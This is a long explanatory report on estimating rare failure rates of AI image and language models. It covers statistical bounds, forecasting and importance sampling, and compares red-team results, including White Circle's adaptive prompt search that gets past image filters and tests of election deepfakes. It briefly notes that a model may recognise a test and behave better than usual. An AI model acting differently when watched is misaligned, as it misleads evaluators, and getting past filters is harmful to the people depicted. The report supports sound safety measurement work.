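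new odds of the higher rate = old odds × ( (1 − p) / (1 − rp) )^n

where p is the higher rate and rp is the lower one. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, so the question is whether the product fails at rate p or half as often. The fraction is slightly below 1, so each clean prompt lowers the odds a little. If p is tiny, the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the odds hardly move.

Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts it takes to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ (tau):

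n ≈ −ln(τ) / ( p × (1 − r) )

| Higher candidate rate | Prompts to halve its odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, those odds have to fall to one to 100, so the last column applies.

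Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. With that limit and a τ of 0.5, the formula gives a boundary of about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher candidate rate is below this, even 100,000 trials without a failure won't halve its odds. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is below the boundary, because the real rates are largely unmeasured.

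A clean result below the boundary still limits how high the failure rate could be. For example, 100,000 trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000. But they do little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 200,000. If both rates were equally likely beforehand, the clean result would lower the odds of the higher one only to about 0.6 to 1.

The limit of 100,000 is also a judgement about how much testing is practical. Feng and colleagues used about 1.6 million attempts to check their forecasts for a single attack and model. If a developer could run three million independent prompts, the boundary would fall to about one in two million.

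It is harder to make prompts independent than to collect many of them. Feng and colleagues repeated the same 159 requests across their attempts, and a list of 100,000 prompts would probably contain many variations on the same ideas. If each idea had 25 variations and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 prompts would provide only as much information as about 29,000 independent ones, and the boundary would rise to roughly 4.7 in 100,000.

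Kaur's calculation also assumes a fixed grader, because the failure rate depends on what the grader counts as a failure. A grader that also flags borderline outputs will find more failures, which could lift a category above the boundary, but the test would then measure a broader kind of harm. False alarms are a more practical problem, because someone would have to check every flag before concluding that the test found no real failures.

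### Why a more discriminating test helps more than a larger one

Kaur extends the argument from prompts fixed in advance to testers who adapt their attacks, by replacing the two failure rates with the testers' success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. If testers have a chance q₁ of breaking an unsafe model and q₀ of breaking an acceptable one, then failing to break a model multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

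Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team doesn't break a given model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would lower the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Even five independent failures would then be weaker evidence than one failure was in the previous case. If the team would break 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in every case, so we can't judge from that rate alone how strong the evidence from a failed attack is.

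These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, testers must try their methods on a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because testers need a model they know is acceptable. The model under test may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the testers' failure look more reassuring than it is.

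A good red team can provide much stronger evidence than a long list of prompts can about whether a skilled attacker can break the product. But it doesn't measure how often a million less skilled users would cause failures.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Two prompts can both pass a test even though one produces a harmful output once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. A count of failures treats them the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference between them to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. The method has five steps:

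1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate, for each one, the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which puts very small and fairly large probabilities on a convenient scale. One in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4.
3. Rank the scores. In a sample of 1,000, about one prompt in 1,000 should reach the highest score, about two in 1,000 should reach the next highest, and so on.
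4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of prompts that score at least s) = a × s + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a sample of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries, and that the fitted line adds 0.5 to the top score for every tenfold increase in prompts:

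| Number of prompts | Highest score | Chance that the most dangerous prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.72 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | −1.22 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

If testers ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would very probably see no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that causes a failure about one time in eight.

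The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small evaluation sets and much larger sets that stood in for real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including evaluation sets of 100 queries, 72%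 were.

Some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a generous margin. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and an error in that direction could lead a developer to release something dangerous. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

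The probability for the most dangerous query is not a failure rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that n queries, with one output each, produce at least one harmful output:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one query produces a failure can be close to 100% even if no single query is likely to produce one. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

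In most of these experiments, the researchers approximated p by calculating the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the harmful information. This takes very little computation, but it leaves out outputs that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. When no query in the evaluation set produced a key term more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. That is encouraging, but the experiment took at least a million outputs.

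The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can fail even when that assumption holds. They took real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the forecast was for a set only eight times as large as the evaluation set.

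Part of their explanation is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt altogether. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that always works, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a line fitted to the other prompts' scores won't predict the failures it causes. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true tail is curved.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely, instead of changing the forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about three. This training could lower the model's scores without making it safer, so they suggest also checking the model with measurements not used in training.

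### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because it takes so many outputs to measure a small p directly. Importance sampling can reduce that number. Testers take outputs from an altered model in which failures are common, and then weight each output to correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of outputs, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader labels output xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The weight p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would produce that exact output, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

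Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to some request once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, there is a 95% chance of seeing none. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and that each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. Of 500 outputs from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

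In this ideal case, the standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would take about five million outputs to be as precise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling for the narrower problem of estimating how often random inputs make a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice for what comes next. It tended to do better than extrapolation on that problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to harmful responses. They used 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and five language models whose weights anyone can download. For each model, they made an altered version that was less likely to refuse.

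They checked the method against direct estimates, made by sampling the original models 10,000 times on every request. The importance sampling estimates generally agreed with the direct ones and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The check is weakest for the rarest failures. If 10,000 direct samples include one harmful response, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful responses in the direct samples, and a request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out this way. Some of their estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too small for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

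The grader's false alarms also carry over into the estimate, because importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's outputs. Making the sampling more efficient doesn't remove them.

Even an accurate estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B from about 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. They confirmed the general pattern by direct sampling on 100 requests. With 100 responses each, 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most effective rewordings produced at least one harmful response from that model.

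A failure rate for the whole product therefore requires estimates for many prompts. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. Their estimates cover any harmful response, whereas Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence. But Angell and colleagues seem to have split the rewordings at random, in which case most of the original requests had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would probably be harder.

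### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the altered model can produce every harmful output the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single estimate can still be badly wrong.

The altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose 90% of the original model's harmful responses are short hints and 10% are detailed instructions, while the altered model almost always writes detailed instructions. A sample of 500 will probably contain no hints, in which case the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. If a hint appears, its weight will be very large and the estimate will jump. Over many repetitions these jumps would offset the low estimates, but a tester who runs the method once will most likely get a low estimate.

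Long outputs make the problem worse because the weight for a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or parts of words). If the original model gives each token a probability only 2% higher than the altered model does, a 500-token response has a weight of about 20,000, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate.

Testers can look for this by checking whether a few outputs account for most of the total weight. But in the example with hints and instructions, the 500 weights could all be similar, and the estimate would look very precise because the sample is missing the outputs that would reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't show whether the altered model has missed a way of failing.

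Their own method trains the altered model to make the rare event more common while discouraging it from concentrating on a few versions of that event. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the established probability. Each estimate used 128 samples after training. This is much stronger evidence about extremely rare events than a comparison with 10,000 direct samples. But the result comes from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, and detecting events such as the presence of particular tokens is a different problem from judging whether a long response is harmful.

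### Closed products, images and video

Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under the original model, and altering a model generally requires its weights. Developers have both the probabilities and the weights, but outside testers of a closed product usually have neither.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps that are each fairly common. If one prompt in ten produces a response of over 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those goes past 2,000, and one in ten of those goes past 4,000, then the chance of passing 4,000 is one in 1,000. At each step, the method starts from the prompts that came closest to the rare event and looks for similar ones. It requires only sending prompts and reading responses. The researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude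 Sonnet 4.6.

They measured excessively long responses from those two models to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates for real use. Length suits this method because a response can be partway to being too long. Many harms have no obvious halfway point, so testers would need a score that rises as an output gets closer to being harmful. *SCARCE* (2026) applies a similar step-by-step approach to jailbreaks of language models.

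No one appears to have published a test of any of these methods on an image or video generator. In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum applied Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to a program that moved around a simulated grid, and they believed they were the first to use it on anything other than a language model. Studies of image generators, such as *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, still count unsafe images directly.

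The forecasting method could in principle work for images, since it needs only a failure probability for each prompt. But making 100 images for each of 1,000 prompts means grading 100,000 images, and most prompts that fail much less than 1% of the time would show no failures. Importance sampling would be harder to adapt, because image generators don't usually provide the probability of a finished image, as language models do for text.

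If OpenAI had found no failures in its 3,112 prompts for Images 2.0, it could have ruled out a failure rate above about one in 1,000 on prompts of that kind. But it would have had no tested way to tell whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in ten million.

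## What the test prompts cover and leave out

The 0.87% failure rate for Images 2.0 applies only to prompts like the 3,112 on OpenAI's list. Even a rate of zero would apply only to prompts like those. A test's coverage is the range of harms, attack types, languages, input types and products it includes. Results also may not hold for later versions of a model, because developers replace models and adjust filters every few months.

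A test can leave out the harm that matters most. In January 2026, people were using Grok to digitally undress others in photos. Researchers said fully nude images were rare and the biggest problem was Grok putting minors in bikinis or underwear on request (Gold, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*). Grok would have scored fairly well on a test that counted only nudity.

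Attack types range from a plain request to software that keeps trying new approaches until one works. Filters may be weaker in languages that their developers tested less, and an English-only test can't detect that.

Someone making a sexual deepfake of a classmate will probably start from a photo, so a test with only text prompts doesn't cover this case. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues describe a similar gap in *BODYBENCH* (2026), for tests of protective noise, an invisible change to a photo meant to stop AI tools from editing it. Nobody had tested these defences against AI undressing, although it is among the best-documented harms of generative AI. The usual tests used unsuitable prompts, edited the wrong areas of the photo and defined success badly, so they overestimated the protection. Qiwei and colleagues judge an attack by how sexualised the edited image is, how natural it looks and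 whether the person is still recognisable.

One model can also behave differently in different products. Gold reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, noticed Grok treating requests for pornography inconsistently between public posts on X and private chats on Grok.com. DALL-E 3 refused far more harmless prompts through ChatGPT than through OpenAI's developer interface.

No test can cover every combination. Nine kinds of harm, five kinds of attack, ten languages, two kinds of input and two products make 1,800 combinations, so 3,112 prompts would give an average of fewer than two per combination. Testers have to choose which combinations to cover, and a reader who doesn't know what they chose can't tell what the rate applies to.

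### A weak category inside a low average

The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each category, weighted by the number of prompts:

overall failure rate = Σ (category's share of prompts × category's failure rate)

Testers decide how much each harm counts toward the overall failure rate when they choose how many prompts to write about it. OpenAI's September test probably had about 3,112 prompts, of which 39 concerned extremism. Failing half of those 39 would add only about 0.6 percentage points to a model's overall rate.

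Testers can also lower the overall failure rate by adding prompts that the product handles well. Images 2.0 failed on 0.36% of the hate prompts in OpenAI's September test. Adding 3,000 more prompts like those would cut its overall failure rate from 1.64% to about 1.0%.

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, tested image generators on five kinds of harm. They work for White Circle, an AI security company, and their software searches for prompts that get past each generator's safeguards. The generators included DALL-E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0. The software requested three images per prompt, and a prompt succeeded if at least one of the three was a violation. These are the estimated success rates:

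| Harm | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

With the five categories weighted equally, DALL-E 3 has the lowest average rate, at 12.5%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-Image-2 and 21.5% for Nano Banana 2. But its rate for nudity is the highest of the three and four times that of GPT-Image-2, so someone worried about sexual images who chose a generator by its average would pick the worst of the three in that category.

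The rows are not perfectly comparable. The researchers confirmed the nudity results by eye. For most of the other figures, they took the share of prompts that an automated grader flagged and multiplied it by the share of flags that people had confirmed in a sample. They also used a different language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL-E 3, because the usual model's prompts produced too few violations.

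### One model, several failure rates

Kaur argues that a harm rate isn't a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the testers try to draw out the harm, which outputs they count, what kind of attacker they have in mind and how they sample. OpenAI's two tests of Images 2.0, with failure rates of 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September, are a mild example. The September results differ much more from White Circle's results for the same model:

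| Harm | OpenAI, September | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Violence | 1.93% | 19.1% |
| Self-harm or self-injury | 1.51% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 31.0% |

The model's weakest area also differs between the two tests. Of these four harms, hate has the lowest failure rate in OpenAI's test and the highest in White Circle's, at 86 times OpenAI's rate.

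White Circle generated three images per prompt, but that explains very little of the difference. Three attempts can at most triple the share of prompts that fail, which would raise 0.36% to about 1.1%. The rest must come from the prompts, the grading or the product's settings.

Measured rates for hate could depend heavily on grading, because people disagree about what counts as hate. When White Circle's team labelled images from DALL-E 3, their agreement on hate was 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For nudity, it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The team's hate rate for GPT-Image-2 also relies on one person's labels for a small sample of images.

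OpenAI ran a fixed list of prompts, while White Circle's software kept adjusting its prompts based on what got past GPT-Image-2. The second method is closer to what a determined attacker does, and it would probably succeed more often.

A fixed list also goes out of date, especially after publication, because developers can block the prompts on it. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 attack prompts that other researchers had released. According to the automated grader, 0.8% worked on DALL-E 3. None worked on GPT-Image-2. By the rule of three, a tester with only that list could have ruled out a failure rate above about 0.15% on such prompts. But White Circle's own prompts made GPT-Image-2 produce explicit nudity 3.3% of the time.

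Whole attack methods can stop working in the same way. The researchers rebuilt three older methods, which succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts with freely downloadable models but on none with DALL-E 3. A developer that tested only those methods would get an excellent result but learn almost nothing about newer attacks.

Filter settings can also determine the result. White Circle built a test system from a downloadable image generator and OpenAI's moderation filters. One attack was trained against a loose setting of the output filter. With the same generator, it produced explicit images 13.0% of the time at that setting and never at a strict one.

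According to Kaur, three conditions must hold before a safety test can support a claim about real use. The test must have enough prompts to separate a real difference from chance. The prompts must represent what people will send after release. The product must also be robust to prompts outside the test, which a developer can't show by blocking 2,048 well-known ones.

Whether test prompts are representative depends on whose behaviour the claim is about. A list that closely resembles ordinary people's queries is good evidence about ordinary use, but it may not resemble real attacks, since attackers may write very different prompts.

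### OpenAI and White Circle on the newer model

OpenAI and White Circle both tested GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in Images 2.5, and got opposite results. OpenAI's failure rate for sexual content was half that of Images 2.0, but EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that White Circle's success rate for nudity more than doubled.

| | OpenAI | White Circle |
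|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A sexual image that breaks OpenAI's policy and reaches the user | Explicit female nudity |
| Prompts | Fixed list | Software adapts them to the model |
| Scoring | One outcome per prompt | Success if any of three images violates |
| Grader | Automated | Automated, with human confirmation in the original study |
| Number of prompts | Probably 193 | About 500 for GPT-Image-2 |
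| Older model | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Flare | 1.04% | 7.8% |

OpenAI's figures are weak evidence of an improvement, since they probably represent two failures instead of four.

White Circle's evidence is stronger, but it also has problems. The 3.3% comes from 1,500 image requests, three for each of about 500 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the Wilson interval would be roughly 2.0% to 5.2%. If Flare was also tested on 500 independent prompts, the rise to 7.8% would be statistically significant.

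But the prompts for GPT-Image-2 weren't independent. They came from the five approaches that had done best in an earlier round, and the software gave more attempts to the ones that kept working. If both models faced 500 prompts, split evenly among five approaches, a correlation of just 0.02 between results from the same approach would make the difference non-significant. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for these rates, but they point out that anyone who calculates one should count prompts rather than images.

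The search for prompts might also have gone better the second time. On White Circle's own test system, runs with the same prompt-writing model had success rates between 3.7% and 5.6%, although the runs varied in length. That gap is much smaller than the one between GPT-Image-2 and Flare. EURweb also reports a rise for Google, from 9.5% with Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% with Nano Banana 2.1.

Flare is therefore probably easier for this kind of attacker to break than its predecessor. OpenAI's results don't contradict that, because a new model can do better on a fixed list of prompts and still do worse against software that looks for prompts outside the list.

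Nobody has established why the newer models did worse. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suspects that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have prioritized capabilities over safeguards.

The grading makes it hard to compare the levels of the two companies' rates. White Circle ignored borderline images, which OpenAI might have counted. White Circle's reviewers also seem to have looked only at images that the automated grader had flagged. In a labelled sample from GPT-Image-2, that grader caught about 15 of 21 explicit images, so the 3.3% rate may be too low.

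The two tests may also have used different products. White Circle used OpenAI's developer interface at its default filter setting, and developers can choose a much more permissive one. OpenAI says its test covered the whole safety system but doesn't say whether the prompts went through ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has extra checks, its users would see fewer failures than White Circle did.

Neither company's figures show how easily someone could make a sexual deepfake of a real person. White Circle's attack uses text prompts, so it doesn't test what happens when a user uploads a photo.

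Both companies have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI sells the product, and White Circle is a security firm whose founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026). In the same article, Kharlapenko complains that safety tests of image generators have no agreed minimum standards. The complaint is supported by the fact that results from two tests of the same model can differ by a factor of 86.

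### Fake election images

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, two organisations published tests of how readily image generators produce political fakes. Their results for ChatGPT seemed to conflict.

NewsGuard, which checks the reliability of online content, asked Images 2.5 for fake, incriminating photos of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates, with one request per candidate. The generator complied with 16 of the 20 requests, or 80%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One picture showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

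Twenty requests is a small test, but it is enough to show a failure this common: the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 58% to 92%. Depending on the model, OpenAI's failure rates for Images 2.5 were 0.35% or 0.71% on political prompts and 1.64% or 1.53% in the "Other" category, which includes compromising fakes of real people.

These rates could all be accurate. OpenAI's percentages for "Other" fit a total of about 914 prompts, with 15 failures for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. If 19 of those prompts resembled NewsGuard's requests and the model failed on about 80% of them, they would account for all 15 failures, and the category's failure rate would still be 1.64%. It's also possible that OpenAI included no such prompts, or that its grader would have accepted some of the pictures that NewsGuard counted as failures. A reader can't tell which from the published table.

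The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested AI tools on election falsehoods between February and August. Every tool it asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced something convincing. The fake images included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a raid on a voter registration drive. In October the centre reran its image prompts on six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*.

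That company appears to be OpenAI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT, which had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round, now consistently drew cartoons instead. Two other generators had become more useful for deception. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled.

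Rerunning the same prompts is a good way to look for changes in a product. It avoids the problem with OpenAI's April and September rates, where the test may have changed along with the safeguards. But if a tester tries a prompt only once in April and once in October, a refusal followed by a success could be chance.

Infobae suggests that NewsGuard got a different result because it used OpenAI's newest generator and asked for pictures of real people. A rule that OpenAI announced in May supports the second reason. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), ChatGPT responds with cartoons when users request images of election interference or images that might discourage voting. The Brennan Center's ballot-stuffing picture falls under that rule. A picture of a candidate at a party with a sex offender shows no election interference,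 so the rule may not have applied, even though the picture could influence voters. Someone who tested only ballot fraud could conclude that OpenAI had largely solved the problem of fake election photos.

The Brennan Center also found that two versions of ChatGPT responded differently to a request for a fake Homeland Security memo. In the first round, the slower version declined, offered a memo with a "fictional" watermark instead, and refused to remove the watermark. The faster version removed it on request. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused outright. Testing only the slower version would have missed the faster version's weakness in the first round.

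Testing one product at a time can miss a failure that involves two. When the centre asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the image generator Runway drew ordinary mail instead. The testers gave that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots. A test of Runway alone might count its picture as safe, and a test of Gemini that used only text prompts would not include the edit.

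### Harms that the law keeps out of tests

The law can prevent any testing for child sexual abuse material, because each time a model failed the test, it would produce an illegal image. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception that would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection organisations, check models without committing an offence.

Watson reports that in the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 6,310 AI-generated images that counted as child sexual abuse material under UK law, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The charity wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test new models thoroughly before release.

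An overall failure rate doesn't show whether a harm was left out of the test, because a category with no prompts adds nothing to the failures or the total. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the Images 2.5 card gives no failure rate for them. Readers can't use the 0.52% or 1.04% rate for sexual content instead, because the filters may treat minors differently from adults.

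Testers who lack legal permission to try to generate sexual images of children can use a harmless substitute. One safeguard is to remove pictures of children from a model's training data so that it never learns to draw them. Researchers have tested this by training models on filtered data and then trying to make them produce pictures of children wearing glasses. This can show whether the model is still able to draw children. It is less useful for a commercial generator that routinely draws children and relies on filters to stop sexual images of them. Those filters are not designed to block a child in glasses, so testing them properly requires either permission to try to generate such images or existing illegal images that the tester may lawfully use.

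## Estimating failure rates in real use

The failure rate in real use is also a weighted average, but the weights depend on what people ask for instead of on which prompts testers write:

rate in real use = Σ (share of real requests of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

A red-team test can estimate the failure rate on each kind of request it includes, but the share of requests that are of each kind has to come from records of real use.

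OpenAI has both kinds of information about its language models. It keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list the results on these prompts alongside the rate at which the same model's replies broke the rules in ChatGPT. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026:

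| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The failure rate on difficult prompts is about 1,200 times the rate in real use for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts test rates into real ones. Violence has the highest rate in the test, while sexual content has the highest in real use. The test prompts about extremism and non-violent wrongdoing produced no failures, although both kinds of failure occurred in ChatGPT.

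According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these tests run without the safeguards that surround the model in the product, which may explain part of the gap.

### How social platforms measure prevalence

The most direct way to measure harm in real use is to take a random sample of what people see and count the violations. Social media companies already do this.

Meta samples content views on Facebook and Instagram, and reviewers label whether the content violates its policies. Prevalence is the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated total number of views. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 (seven or eight in every 10,000) were of adult nudity or sexual activity that broke the rules.

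YouTube publishes a similar figure called the violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. YouTube leaves out spam and any livestream that hasn't become an ordinary video. Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017.

Both companies could have used the share of posts or videos instead. Meta weights by views because a violating post might reach a million people or nobody, and the company wants to measure the effect on its users. The metric assumes that harm is proportional to views, which is reasonable for a gory video that upsets whoever sees it. The assumption works less well for a sexual deepfake of a teenager, which might do serious harm with only 200 views if they all come from people at the same school.

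Measured prevalence can also change when the content hasn't. In late 2025, the rate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. YouTube tightened its gambling policy in 2025, which slightly raised its violative view rate. YouTube's confidence intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes.

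### Sampling rare content

Random sampling requires a large sample when violations are rare. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube needs about 100 violating videos in a sample to estimate a rate to within 20%. With 100, the standard error is about 10% of the rate. Finding 100 takes 125,000 views at a prevalence of 0.08% and 100 million views at a prevalence of one in a million.

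Meta uses stratified sampling for some violations, which means that it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Suppose 1% of views take place in groups where 5% of views show a violation, and only 0.002% of the remaining views do. The overall prevalence is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.002% ≈ 0.052%

A random sample of 10,000 views would include about five violations. If the company instead takes 5,000 views from the risky groups and 5,000 from everywhere else, it will find about 250 violations in the risky groups alone. It then weights the two measured rates by the true share of views that each rate covers, as in the formula, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the result. The standard error falls from 44% of the prevalence to about 13%.

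A single violation among the 5,000 ordinary views can noticeably change the estimate. About 90% of the time, these views contain no violations and the estimate is around 0.05%. If they contain one, the estimate rises to about 0.07%. Liu warns that sampling low-risk content less heavily makes violations there even sparser, and that the usual confidence intervals can then be too narrow.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company sets that chance by multiplying the item's views by a classifier's risk score, then corrects for the uneven chances when it calculates the prevalence. Importance sampling of a model's rare outputs uses the same idea. In three policy areas, Pinterest's method put 6 to 11 times as many violating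 items in the sample as selecting by views alone. A worse classifier would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

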